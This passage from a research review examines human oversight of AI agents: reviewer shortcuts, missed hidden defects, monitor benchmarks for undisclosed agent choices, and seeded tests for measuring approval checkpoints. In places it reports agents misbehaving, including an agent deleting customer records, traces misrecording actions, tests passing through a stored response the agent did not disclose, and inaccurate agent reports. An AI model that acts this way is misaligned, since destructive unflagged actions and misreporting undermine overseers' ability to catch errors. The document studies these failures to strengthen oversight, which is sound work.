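In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026) interviewed 17 developers in July and August 2025 and identified four kinds of oversight work. Developers set limits and standing instructions before a task, drafted a plan with the agent, watched it work, and reviewed the result. They talked most about reviewing and said they rarely watched. Dhanorkar and colleagues suggest this was because the developers split their work into small tasks that an agent finished quickly. People have more reason to watch an agent during longer tasks, but less time to do it.

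Reviewing was hard because the developers hadn't written the code and understood it only superficially. When they asked the agent to fix something, they felt they had to read everything again in case the agent had changed other parts. One developer still read and approved every line of software that other teams depended on. Others took shortcuts, especially with prototypes. The table applies the four main shortcuts to the shop's agent.

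| Shortcut | Why it would miss the deletion of customer records |
|---|---|
| Treat the agent's plan as a record of what it did | The agent wrote its plan before it found the duplicate records. |
| Treat passing tests as proof that the work is correct | The tests cover the code that sends receipts, not the order histories. |
| Skim the output and the agent's summary | The summary may truthfully report that receipts now reach the right address. |
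| Trust the agent in unfamiliar areas | An engineer who doesn't know the database can't tell that the older records hold orders. |

One developer released a feature written in Go, a programming language they hadn't known a month earlier, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another gave the same prompt to two agents and trusted the answer more when the agents agreed, which helps only if they tend to make different mistakes.

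Dhanorkar and colleagues regard these shortcuts as necessary adaptations, not laziness, because nobody can follow everything an agent does. All 17 developers used agents regularly, and 12 worked at the same company as the researchers. The interviews show that experienced people take these shortcuts, but not how often the shortcuts fail.

### Hidden defects in code that passes its checks

In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) measured how often people find defects in an agent's code. They analysed the work of 36 people with at least basic knowledge of Python, most of whom rated themselves intermediate programmers. Each participant used a coding agent for six short tasks, in two rounds of three. In every round, the agent produced one correct solution, one with a hidden defect and one with an obvious defect.

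Participants had to get each solution through automatic checks whose contents they couldn't see. The correct code and the code with the hidden defect passed, but the code with the obvious defect failed, and a comment explained the problem. The instructions warned that the checks covered only basic functionality. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on when the checks passed and they were satisfied.

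Participants fixed 10 of the 36 hidden defects in the first round. The researchers then showed them how their solutions had performed, and they fixed 18 of 35 in the second round. Over both rounds, beginners fixed 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. People who often used AI agents did no better than those who rarely used them.

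Participants rarely suspected that they had missed a defect. In 34 of the 43 cases where they had (79%), they rated their confidence that the solution met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Their average confidence was almost as high when they missed a defect as when they fixed one. Feedback after the first round didn't noticeably improve this.

Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative. Sixteen participants fixed one hidden defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking almost one point higher for the one they fixed. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they fixed the defect (10.8 minutes) than on tasks where they missed it (5.8 minutes), though some of the extra time must have gone into the repair.

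Asking the agent to write better tests may not solve the problem, because someone has to judge the tests. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (2026) reports an experiment in which 86 Python programmers assessed assertions, which are statements a computer can check about what code should do. They judged 74% of the correct assertions accurately but only 49% of the incorrect ones, and were similarly confident about both.

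### Where the checking broke down

One task in *Looks Fine to Me* was to add up each member's charges, allowing for refunds and cancellations. The agent's code treated a refund as a cancellation and ignored it. If a member paid $40 and later got $40 back, the total should have been zero, but the code would have given $40.

Rerunning the supplied example wouldn't necessarily reveal this defect. Testing a cancelled charge wouldn't either, because the code handled cancellations correctly. A participant had to test a refund or spot the mistake in the code, then correct it and check the correction. Nine of the 12 people who got this task with the hidden defect fixed it, the best result for any task. Only one of 12 fixed a defect that merged two back-to-back classes into a single booking. The code used "less than or equal to" instead of "less than".

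Dissanayake and colleagues traced how far participants got with each hidden defect.

| How far the participant got | Number of cases |
|---|---|
| Ran only the required checks | 6 |
| Checked in a general way, for example by rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to "check" its code | 23 |
| Tested a plausible risk, but not the one that mattered | 5 |
| Produced evidence of the defect, but didn't recognise it | 5 |
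| Recognised the defect, but didn't manage to fix it | 4 |
| Fixed the defect | 28 |

In 34 of the 43 failures, the participant never produced evidence that could have exposed the defect. Participants did more than the required checks in 65 of the 71 cases, so lack of effort doesn't explain most of these failures. They did extra checks about equally often in both rounds, but the share of defects they recognised rose from 31% to 54%. They seem to have improved by choosing better checks and reading the results more carefully.

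### Does a visible failure make people more careful?

Participants readily noticed the obvious defects, which the checks had flagged. When a hidden defect came in the task right after an obvious one, they fixed it in 12 of 24 cases (50%). When one correct task came between the two, they fixed it in only 1 of 11 (9%). An obvious defect may therefore make people more attentive only until the agent next completes a task correctly.

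The second figure comes from just six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues call the evidence suggestive. It also calls for caution because it is so low. Participants who came to the hidden defect before the obvious one in a round fixed about 39% of hidden defects, so if the six people's renewed attention had simply worn off, their rate should have fallen back to about 39%, not to 9%. Either a success after a failure made them unusually trusting, or they happened to be worse at finding defects.

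The overall rate of 39% also depends heavily on which defects the researchers chose, since the rates for individual tasks ranged from 8% to 75%. The tasks were short, and an agent working on a large codebase would give a reviewer much more to read. But the participants had more reason to be suspicious than most reviewers do, because two-thirds of the agent's solutions were defective.

### Finding errors in an agent's trace

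A computer use agent often produces an answer instead of code, so there may be no test to run. The user can read its trace, a record of its steps that usually includes explanations and screenshots. In their first study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues asked the 12 employees to run three tasks at once with Magentic-UI. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium.

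Ten of the 12 final answers about the aquarium were wrong, most often because the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. This happened to six participants. Three of them noticed, but none of those three reached the right answer. In another task, the trace recorded three items in a shopping basket that held two, and the participant believed the trace.

The full trace was long and repetitive, so the researchers designed three summaries of it. Twelve people, eight of them from the first study, used the summaries to judge answers the agent had already produced.

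| Summary | What it showed | Wrong answers recognised | Average time on a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flowchart** | The agent's main actions, in order | 39% | 7.1 minutes |
| **Citation** | A short explanation, with links to screenshots | 52% | 4.9 minutes |
| **Specification** | A checklist of the task's requirements and a list of the agent's assumptions | 65% | 9.0 minutes |

People who accepted a wrong answer often said the agent had approached the task sensibly. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable." But a sensible list of steps doesn't show that the agent carried out each one properly. "Find the affected customers, remove the duplicates, correct the code" would also look reasonable to the shop's engineer. Each summary came with different questions, only two of which had wrong answers, so the questions may explain some of the difference between summaries.

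The researchers then built an interface that linked the checklist and assumptions to the full trace. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with it and four with a version of the ordinary interface. Half the answers were wrong. Overall accuracy was 77% with the new interface and 73% with the ordinary one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of 24 wrong answers with each interface, so the small gain came entirely from rejecting fewer correct answers.

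When participants recognised a wrong answer, they took 230 seconds with the new interface, compared with 271 without it. But when they accepted a wrong answer, their average confidence was 4.8 out of 7 with the new interface, compared with 3.6 without it. The checklist may have contributed to the higher confidence because it relied on the agent's trace. If the trace wrongly recorded a requirement as met, participants saw a green tick beside it. With so few participants, the sizes of these effects are very uncertain, but the results are a reason to test a clearer display before assuming that it improves oversight.

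### Choices the agent didn't mention

The aquarium charged residents of Washington State a different price, and the agent assumed that the family lived elsewhere. Only two of the 12 participants noticed. The assumption affected the answer, though it wasn't exactly an error, because nobody had told the agent where the family lived.

Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *What Did the Agent Actually Do?*, built AgentMonBench, a benchmark that tests how well AI monitors, rather than people, find consequential choices that an agent didn't bring to its user's attention. Each of its three parts has 100 examples, and scores run from 0 to 1.

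| Part | What the monitor has to find | Scores of eight models |
|---|---|---|
| **SpecGAP** | Important behaviour in the code that the written requirements leave open | 0.12 to 0.49 |
| **SilentSwap** | Changes that contradict the requirements although every existing test still passes | 0.13 to 0.69 |
| **FeedbackTrace** | A decision that a real user later objected to, using only the record from before the objection | 0.26 to 0.51 |

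For SilentSwap, researchers created 500 changes that altered documented behaviour without causing any existing test to fail. Code can therefore pass its tests and still be wrong in many ways. The researchers chose only changes that the tests missed, so the 500 cases don't show how often tests miss such changes by accident.

In FeedbackTrace, three of the models did worse on longer sessions, citing a relevant piece of evidence in 67% of the shortest third but 42% of the longest third. Software that Sun and colleagues wrote to group related evidence improved most scores, but the best score for identifying the decision in FeedbackTrace was still 0.52.

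They also tried this software with OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, on five research tasks. In one, a test of a connection to an outside service passed by reusing a stored response, so nobody had checked the live connection. Codex disclosed this only when it used the review software. These five selected cases illustrate the problem but don't show how common it is.

People might do better than these models because they know what they want from a task, which may not be in the record, but they have less time to read the record. FeedbackTrace can't show whether people do better, because it contains only decisions that a user noticed and objected to.

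### Which errors do people find?

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared several kinds of error directly in *From Review to Reuse*. Twenty regular users of AI agents judged whether finished office tasks had succeeded. In some sessions they had only the chat with the agent and its output, while in others they also had a diagram of the agent's steps, which they could open and rerun. Every run contained an error, caused either by the agent or by a faulty prompt.

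| Error | Found with chat only | Found with the diagram |
|---|---|---|
| One of the three required spreadsheets was missing. | 4 of 6 | 5 of 5 |
| Relevant and irrelevant articles went to each other's destinations. | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| The agent accepted a fictional place in a CV as European. | 2 of 6 | 3 of 6 |
| The agent added customer reviews that were already in the spreadsheet. | 0 of 5 | 2 of 6 |

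Participants found the missing spreadsheet fairly easily even without the diagram. The diagram helped most with the misdirected articles, because it showed the wrong route, and less with the fictional place, which was a factual error. To find the repeated reviews, participants had to notice that the agent had read the old reviews but never used them to filter the new ones.

People who looked only at the output judged the run correctly in 1 of 10 sessions. One of them saw three CVs in the folder and three rows in the spreadsheet, and "assumed it worked". Those who compared different sources, such as the instructions and the output, were right in 17 of 23 sessions. Careful people may both compare more and judge better, so comparing may not explain the whole difference. Every run had failed, so someone who always answered "failure" would have been right every time, and the study can't show how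 often people reject good work.

In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) searched 20,574 real sessions with coding agents for places where developers objected to what the agent had done. Such problems became less common overall, but broken constraints and inaccurate reports by the agent made up a growing share of them. Inaccurate reports are a particular problem for reviewers who rely on the agent's summary. The method misses any error that no developer noticed.

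Most of the experiments had between 12 and 36 participants, and most used errors that the researchers had planted or selected, so the rates are rough. But the results are similar for code, web research and office tasks. People mostly find errors that cause a visible failure or leave an obvious gap. They often miss an error if they have to think of the right thing to check, such as a refund or an estimated price. The shop's deletion is hard to find because the engineer would have to think of looking for old orders.

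## How can an organisation tell whether its human checkpoints work?

A company's ordinary logs show what its reviewers decided and when, but not whether they were right. To find out, the company has to investigate past requests or plant requests whose correct answer it already knows.

### What the logs can show

IMDA suggests tracking how often people reject or modify an agent's actions (the override rate) and how long they take to respond. It says a low override rate "may signal" rubber-stamping, and a short response time may signal automation bias or fatigue. It also suggests looking for "outlier" reviewers whose decisions differ greatly from the norm.

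The override rate falls when reviewers stop reading, but it also falls when the agent improves. A change in the rate is more informative if the agent and its tasks have stayed the same. In its guidance *Human review*, the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, expects organisations to log each override with the reason for it. The reasons help to separate careful overrides from careless ones, but the log doesn't cover harmful requests that reviewers approved.

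Response times can reveal approvals that came too fast for anyone to have read the request. If the online shop's engineer approves the deletion of 1,840 customer records after one second, she hasn't checked what else is in them. A long response time is much weaker evidence of a careful check, because she may have been away from her desk. Times are also hard to compare between screens that present requests differently. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, reviewers who used the ledger of consequences were faster than those who read the full log, but approved no more of the harmful requests.

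An outlier may be the team's best reviewer. If three of the shop's engineers approve everything and a fourth refuses 5% of requests, the fourth may be the only one reading them. Agreement between reviewers isn't reassuring in itself. Jarmak (2026), in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, points out that two graders who pass everything are useless, even though they agree 100% of the time.

### Two reviewers who both approve 97%

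Suppose 10 of 10,000 requests are harmful. One reviewer refuses those 10, plus 290 others on reasonable grounds, such as an unclear command. A second reviewer refuses 300 at random.

| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| **Approval rate** | 97% | 97% |
| **Harmful requests caught** | 10 of 10 | 0.3 of 10 on average |
| **Harmless requests refused** | 2.9% | 3.0% |
| **Share of all decisions that were correct** | 97.1% | 96.9% |

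The random reviewer has about a 74% chance of catching none of the harmful requests. But the two reviewers have the same approval rate and override rate, and would have the same response times if the random reviewer waited a little before clicking. Their overall accuracy is also nearly the same, and both are less accurate than someone who approves everything, who would be right 99.9% of the time.

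Anthropic reported the same 97% approval rate for permission prompts in Claude Code. That figure alone can't show whether users are more like the careful reviewer or the random one. An approval rate is conclusive only at 100%, because a person who approves every request can't be catching any bad ones.

### Catch rate and false-alarm rate

A useful measurement needs two numbers: the catch rate, *H*, and the false-alarm rate, *FA*, which is the share of harmless requests that a reviewer refuses. Signal detection theory, a standard method in psychology, combines them in two ways. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) applies it to people who check AI-assisted work:

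*d*′ = Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*H*) − Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*FA*)

*c* = −½ [Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*H*) + Φ<sup>−1</sup>(*FA*)]

Φ<sup>−1</sup> converts a rate into a position on the normal bell curve. Sensitivity, *d*′, measures how well the reviewer can tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and it is zero for the random reviewer. The criterion, *c*, measures how much evidence of a problem the reviewer needs before refusing, so a lower *c* means a more suspicious reviewer. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of AI overseers, explains that an accuracy score can change because of a change in either *d*′ or *c*, and that the two call for different remedies.

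The results from Hossain and colleagues show why this matters. Volunteers who saw a short description caught 45% of harmful requests and refused 8.3% of harmless ones, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.3 and a *c* of about 0.8. With the ledger, the rates were 75.8% and 14.2%, so *d*′ was about 1.8 and *c* about 0.2. The ledger therefore seems to have helped people tell the requests apart, but it also made them readier to refuse. (These figures come from group averages, so they are rough.)

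The share of threats that reviewers catch can be very misleading without the share of safe actions they block. scalex.dev's *Humans missed 1 in 3 threats approving AI agent commands* analysed 409,000 decisions from a developer's browser game in which players approve or refuse a coding agent's commands under time pressure. About 35% of players caught every threat, but some of them did so by blocking every command. Only 21% of players caught every threat while blocking no more than a fifth of the safe commands.

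How suspicious a reviewer should be depends on how common harm is and what each mistake costs. If correct decisions have no separate value, the best rule is to refuse when the evidence is at least β times as likely to come from a harmful request as from a harmless one, where

β = (harmless requests / harmful requests) × (cost of a wrong refusal / cost of a missed harm)

The example has 999 harmless requests for each harmful one. If a wrong refusal costs the shop $20 and a missed harm costs $50,000, β is about 0.4, so the engineer should refuse even when the evidence slightly favours a harmless request. If a missed harm costs only $100, β is about 200, and she should refuse only on strong evidence. So no single override rate is right for every checkpoint.

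### Planting harmful requests

Checking a random sample of past decisions gives a reasonable estimate of the false-alarm rate, because harmless requests are plentiful. It gives a poor estimate of the catch rate, because the sample will contain few harmful requests. In an example from Jarmak, 20 of 1,000 items are defective, so a random sample of 100 contains about two defects, and missing one of them changes the measured catch rate by 50 percentage points.

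A seeded test solves this by adding requests the company knows are harmful. At the shop, the software could occasionally replace the text of a real permission prompt with a request to delete customer records, as Anthropic's experimenters did with their dangerous command. Approving the fake request would not run anything. The software would record the engineer's answer, tell her it was a test, and then show the real request. It should tell her even if she refuses, because otherwise she may investigate an attack that never happened.

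Airports have used seeded tests for years. Many countries require a system that adds a fictitious gun or explosive to the X-ray image of a traveller's bag (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026, *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*). Screeners who spot the threat learn at once that it was a test, and those whose monthly results fall below a set standard must take remedial training. For AI agents, *Stop Pressing 1*, Sabri's poster for the hacker conference DEF CON, presents a framework for measuring oversight, along with open-source software that makes an agent misbehave in reproducible ways.

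The company should also test whether a refusal has any effect. Jarmak distinguishes an effective gate from an advisory review, in which a person's rejection is recorded but the action can still run. The company can check this by refusing a deletion on a copy of its database and seeing whether the records are still there.

### How many planted requests are enough?

Anthropic's testers caught 143 of 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. A simple 95% confidence interval for a rate *p* measured on *n* cases is

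*p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*) / *n*)

Here that is 13.6% plus or minus 2.1 percentage points. The formula fails with small samples. If a team catches 3 of 20 planted requests, the formula gives a lower limit below zero. The table uses the Wilson interval, a standard alternative that avoids this.

| Planted requests caught | Measured catch rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 143 of 1,053 | 13.6% | 11.6% to 15.8% |
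| 3 of 20 | 15% | 5% to 36% |
| 18 of 20 | 90% | 70% to 97% |
| 20 of 20 | 100% | 84% to 100% |
| 90 of 100 | 90% | 83% to 94% |

Testing a team with 20 harmful requests is enough to reveal a very poor checkpoint, since a team that catches only 3 of them almost certainly misses more than half of such requests overall. But a team that catches all 20 might still be missing one in seven, so a test of this size can't show that a checkpoint is good. To measure a catch rate near 50% to within about 10 percentage points, a company needs roughly 100 cases, and to measure it to within 5 points it needs nearly 400.

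These intervals assume that the cases are independent. Each of Anthropic's testers saw one dangerous command, but a small team has to give several to each person, and a careless engineer will tend to miss all of them. Twenty cases shared among four engineers may therefore provide only as much information as about ten independent ones.

### Rare harms are easier to miss

A company could collect 100 cases quickly by planting them often, but the measured catch rate would probably be too high. In 2005 Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner found that people searching images missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*. A test with targets in half the images would have shown a 93% catch rate for a job where the true rate was 70%.

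Professionals also miss rare targets. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites miss rates as high as 30% for radiologists and 95% for baggage screeners. One cause may be mind wandering, which Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) studied in 60 people in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. The size of the effect may differ for reading commands, which is a different task from searching images. But the effect is still a reason to distrust high catch rates from tests with many threats, such as the browser game, where about 34% of commands were harmful.

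Planted cases also change how people treat real ones. Becker and colleagues had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls in 250 displays, 10% of which contained one. The researchers then added 50 displays with feedback on each. Half of these contained a T for one group of students, and all of them did for the other. Both groups found more of the Ts in the original 250. Further experiments suggested that the extra targets helped by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets of the same kind.

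The catch rate the shop measures therefore applies only while it keeps planting requests at the same frequency. Also, if the shop plants only deletions, its engineers may get better at spotting deletions but not at noticing when the agent sends customer data to an outside address.

If the shop's four engineers answer 200 prompts a day between them, planting one harmful request in every 200 prompts would take 100 working days to produce 100 cases, but harmful requests would remain rare. Planting one in every ten would take only five days, but the engineers would soon expect them.

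Reviewers may also learn to recognise the tests. A planted command is easy to spot if it has nothing to do with the agent's current task or always uses the same wording. The engineers would then catch every test but perhaps none of the real threats. The shop can reduce this problem by basing tests on its own past incidents and fitting each one to the session in which it appears. If the catch rate rises over several months, it should try a new kind of harmful request. A sharp drop would suggest that the engineers had learned to spot the familiar tests rather than harmful requests in general.

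### Who decides what is harmful?

A seeded test needs an answer key, and people may disagree about what belongs in it. Researchers often measure agreement with kappa:

κ = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

Suppose two reviewers both approve 85 of 100 actions, both refuse 5 and disagree on 10. They agree on 90%, but two people who each approve 90% of actions would agree on 82% by chance, so κ is only 0.44.

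Turan's three simulated reviewers showed moderate agreement (a kappa of 0.52) on the 125 coding-agent actions. Agreement between pairs ranged from 0.42 for the cautious and pragmatic reviewers to 0.71 for the cautious and strict-compliance reviewers. The majority verdict matched Turan's own labels for 74% of actions. A company that treated one person's labels as the correct answers could therefore count many defensible decisions as mistakes.

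Real people disagree too. About 46% of the browser game's players approved a command that displays a user's shell settings file. The command is harmless unless the file contains secrets, which it would expose, and the players couldn't know whether the file contained any.

People seem to agree more about facts, such as what a tool can do, than about whether its risk is acceptable. For *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, three people labelled 120 tools by the sensitivity of the data they handle and by whether they affect other people, money or the physical world. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.89.

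The better test cases are requests that look ordinary but that nobody would defend once they knew the facts. Blatant threats also avoid disputes, but they are the easiest to catch. In the game, players missed 11.7% of obviously destructive commands and 35% of those that went beyond the agent's task, such as reading stored passwords. The shop's deletion would be a good test case, because no engineer would approve it knowing that 6,200 orders would disappear. So would the threat that players missed most often, a command to run a familiar-looking script that sent data to an outside address. The script's contents appeared in the log just above the prompt, but 65% of players approved the command.

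### The minimum record

The ICO expects organisations to document their sampling method, sample size, target accuracy and tolerance, and to report the results to senior management. It also suggests "mystery shopping", in which reviewers are given deliberately misleading information. A company that claims its checkpoint works should be able to produce at least the following, shown here with invented figures for the shop.

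| What to record | The shop's entry |
|---|---|
| **Scope** | All permission prompts for the coding agent, over 100 working days, with the same model and approval screen throughout |
| **Target**, set in advance | Catch at least 80% of planted requests |
| **Planted requests** | 100 among 20,000 prompts, 25 of each type, with two engineers from another team agreeing that each was harmful |
| **Catch rate** | 62%, with an interval from 52% to 71% |
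| **Catch rate by type** | Obvious destruction 23 of 25, reading passwords 15, sending data outside 13, deletions with hidden consequences 11 |
| **Catch rate by engineer** | From 10 of 25 to 21 of 25 |
| **False alarms** | 400 real requests refused, and 30 of a sample of 100 refusals judged needless |
| **Enforcement** | All 20 refusals tested on a copy of the database stopped the action |
| **Actions nobody reviewed** | 30% of shell commands ran under saved approval rules |
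| **Harm found later** | Two harmful actions that an engineer had approved |

The row on unreviewed actions matters because the catch rate covers only requests that reach a person. If harmful shell commands were as likely as others to run under a saved rule, the engineers would stop about 43% of them (0.70 × 0.62), not 62%.

The shop couldn't claim from these results that its checkpoint met the target, because even the top of the interval is below 80%. The breakdown by type is more worrying than the average. The engineers caught almost all the commands that looked dangerous, but they approved 14 of the 25 deletions with hidden consequences, which is the kind of deletion that destroyed the order histories.

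## What improves human oversight, and what weakens it over time?

A company whose reviewers miss too many planted requests, as the online shop's did, can try making them think before they see the agent's proposal, explaining the proposal better, holding them accountable, or training them. Researchers have tested most of these remedies on people who took advice from an AI, but only a few on people who supervised an agent. In one of the best experiments, a remedy more than tripled the share of AI errors that people corrected, but they still did worse in cases where the AI was wrong than people who had no AI.

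A remedy also has to keep working. Some evidence suggests that people who use AI regularly become worse at working without it, although a later study found no lasting decline.

### Thinking before seeing the answer

People who see an AI's answer first tend to stay close to it, which psychologists call anchoring. A cognitive forcing function interrupts this as people decide, for example by making them give their own answer before they see the AI's.

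*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three such designs on 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate and chose a replacement. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient 75% of the time. In the ordinary designs, its suggestion appeared at once with an explanation. In the forcing designs, participants either answered before seeing the suggestion and could then revise, waited 30 seconds for it, or clicked a button to see it.

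| Right ingredient picked | No AI | Suggestion and explanation at once | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All meals** | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| **Meals where the AI was wrong** | 49% | 8% | 27% |

The measure of automation bias used earlier, *b*, fell from 84% to 45%. That is a large improvement, but people in the forcing designs still followed the AI's wrong suggestion 48% of the time, compared with 64% in the ordinary designs. The three forcing designs did not differ significantly, so the experiment doesn't show that committing to an answer works better than waiting for one.

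Overall accuracy barely changed. The averages imply that people in the forcing designs were right about 67% of the time when the AI was right, compared with 72% in the ordinary designs, so they probably rejected some good advice too. The shop should accept that trade. If the same differences applied to 1,000 of its requests, one of them harmful, forcing would save about $9,500 in expected losses, at the earlier costs of $50,000 for a missed harm and $20 for a wrong refusal. It would add about $1,000 in wrong refusals and, if each request came with a 30-second wait, another $1,000 in engineers' time. But participants answered only 12 scored questions with each design, and an engineer who faced the same delay hundreds of times might spend it looking at another window.

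Buçinca and colleagues also found that people tended to do better when the AI was wrong if they used designs they trusted and liked less. A company that chooses its approval screen by user satisfaction could therefore choose a bad one. The designs also helped some people more than others. When the researchers counted only answers with both the right ingredient and the best replacement, people who enjoy effortful thinking went from 2% to 11% correct when the AI was wrong. Other people went from 3% to 6%, an increase that could be due to chance.

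Nobody in this experiment supervised an agent, and the remedy is harder to apply to one. Participants could judge a photograph unaided in seconds, but the shop's engineer has to investigate the fault before she can say which database command is right. The software could show her an easier question before the deletion command, such as what should happen to a customer's two records. She might answer that the shop should merge them and keep the orders, and could then compare the command with her answer. This is practical for a few important requests a day.

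### When explanations help

Explanations did not protect people from the AI's errors in the meals experiment. When the AI was wrong, participants who saw an explanation immediately answered correctly only 8% of the time. Buçinca and colleagues suggest that people seldom study each explanation and instead take its presence as a sign that the AI is competent.

*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (2022) finds that explanations can reduce over-reliance without any forcing, depending on how much effort the task and the checking take. This would explain why experiments disagree, since people have little reason to check an explanation if checking it takes as much work as solving the problem.

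The shop's agent could explain its deletion by writing that the older records are duplicates and therefore safe to remove, but the engineer would have to investigate the database herself to check that. If the agent instead wrote that 6,200 orders belong to those records and linked to the query that counted them, she could check the claim in seconds and see the mistake. Evidence from agents fits this distinction reasonably well. Volunteers stopped more harmful requests when the screen by Hossain and colleagues showed them the relevant facts, but the clearer display that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built from the agent's own trace didn't help people recognise more wrong answers.

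### Comparing oversight designs for agents

In *Comparing Human Oversight Strategies for Computer-Use Agents*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared whole designs instead of single features. Forty-eight people supervised agents on live websites under four strategies, which differed in how they divided the work between person and agent and in how closely the person took part.

The choice of strategy more reliably affected how often people encountered problematic actions than whether they corrected the ones they could see. The agent took fewer problematic actions under plan-based strategies, but people were not correspondingly better at stopping those that still occurred. No strategy was best on every user rating, and the clearest differences between contexts were in trust. Chen and colleagues' qualitative findings suggest that having controls to intervene wasn't enough, because people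 also had to recognise during the run when their judgement was needed.

Reducing the number of harmful actions an agent attempts helps even if reviewers stop the same share of them. If an agent attempts ten harmful actions and reviewers stop 20% of them, eight take effect. A planning stage that halved the attempts would reduce this to four. Achieving the same result through better review alone would require stopping 60% of the original ten, which is a lot to expect of any remedy discussed here.

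This may also give a better reason to value the rejections by Claude Code's users, who turn down 39% of plans. Some may prevent harmful actions that no permission prompt would have shown. But 48 participants are too few to rule out modest differences in how well people intervene. Plan review also can't catch a step that the agent adds later, such as the shop's deletion. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues also cite a study by He and colleagues in which involving users in planning didn't lead them to trust the agent appropriately.

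People can also share the work with agents. In Collaborative Gym, a test environment described by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, teams of real users and agents did better than agents alone. But communication errors occurred in 65% of the cases with real users, so someone has to spend time sorting out misunderstandings.

### Accountability for accuracy

People may check more carefully if they expect to explain how they reached a decision. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students showed less automation bias when they had to answer for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions.

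The effect is less clear among professionals. *Automation bias*, by Mosier, Skitka and colleagues, simulated the work of airline-style cockpit crews and varied how accountable the pilots were. Imposing accountability made no significant difference, but results did vary with how accountable the pilots themselves felt. *Decision Making In A High-Tech World*, on experiments with students and commercial pilots, likewise reports that people who felt accountable for how they used the automation checked it more and made fewer errors. But conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more, so these correlations don't show that a company can produce the feeling by announcing a rule.

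Oversight also depends on what people have to answer for. As long as the shop's manager judges the engineer by how much code she finishes, adding her name to the approval log is unlikely to make her check more. Having a colleague pick a few of her approvals each week and ask how she checked them would probably work better. This would take time from both of them, and no published experiment seems to have measured its effect on people who approve agents' actions.

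*The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), a primer from the research institute Data & Society, advises companies to make people responsible for oversight only if they have the time, training, authority and expertise to intervene.

### Training and written reasons

Telling people about automation bias has a limited effect. The students Skitka warned made fewer commission errors but just as many omission errors. Letting people experience the automation's failures may work better. Bahner, Hüper and Manzey tested this in *Misuse of automated decision aids* (2008) with 24 people who diagnosed faults in a simulated process plant. Those who had experienced rare failures of the diagnostic aid during training checked its advice more thoroughly afterwards, though still not completely.

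The nearest evidence from agents is the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, in which participants fixed a larger share of the hidden defects after seeing their first results. Everyone saw their results, so ordinary practice could explain some of the improvement. One bad experience probably isn't enough to keep people careful, since the extra care that followed a visible failure seemed to vanish after the agent's next success. The requests the shop plants to measure its catch rate could give engineers more lasting training if it promptly tells them what they missed.

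Training people in advance may still help less than prompting them when they make a decision. Buçinca and colleagues cite research on medical diagnosis in which forcing functions at the time of decision improved accuracy more than teaching doctors about bias beforehand.

Written justification, which IMDA suggests for high-risk approvals, is one way to interrupt a reviewer at that moment. It should slow her down and leave a record that a colleague can question. No experiment seems to show how much it raises the catch rate for agents' actions. Dissanayake and colleagues distinguish perceived oversight (how careful people think they were), behavioural oversight (what they did to check) and effective oversight (whether they found and fixed the defect). A text box reliably produces only some behaviour, because the engineer could fill it with an empty sentence such as "duplicates, safe to remove",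 or ask a chatbot to write something longer.

A question she can't answer without looking, such as how many orders belonged to the records, would be better. Suppose answering took two minutes, or $4 of her time. The deletion had an expected loss of $500, so the question would be worth asking even if it raised her catch rate by only one percentage point. On a routine code edit with an expected loss of $4, such a question could save no more than it cost.

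### The irony of automation

In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described an irony of automation. Designers automate what they can and leave people to watch the system and take over when it fails. But people keep their skills by using them, and they know what a system is doing partly because they are operating it. As the automation improves, they get less practice and are less prepared for the unusual failures they still have to handle.

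Some of the best recent data on this come from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for growths in the bowel. Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres. In late 2021 the centres began to use AI that marks possible growths on the screen, switching it on or off according to the date. The researchers compared examinations done without AI in the three months before its introduction and the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancer, fell from 28.4% to 22.4%.

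The drop of 6 percentage points has a 95% interval from 1.6 to 10.5, and it remained after the researchers adjusted for age and sex. All the doctors had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies, so experience didn't prevent it. But the two periods involved different patients, who weren't randomly assigned. *Augmentation or erosion?* notes that seasonal variation, other trends or a change in the kinds of patients could explain the result. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, hardly changed, though they were too rare for the study to detect a small decline.

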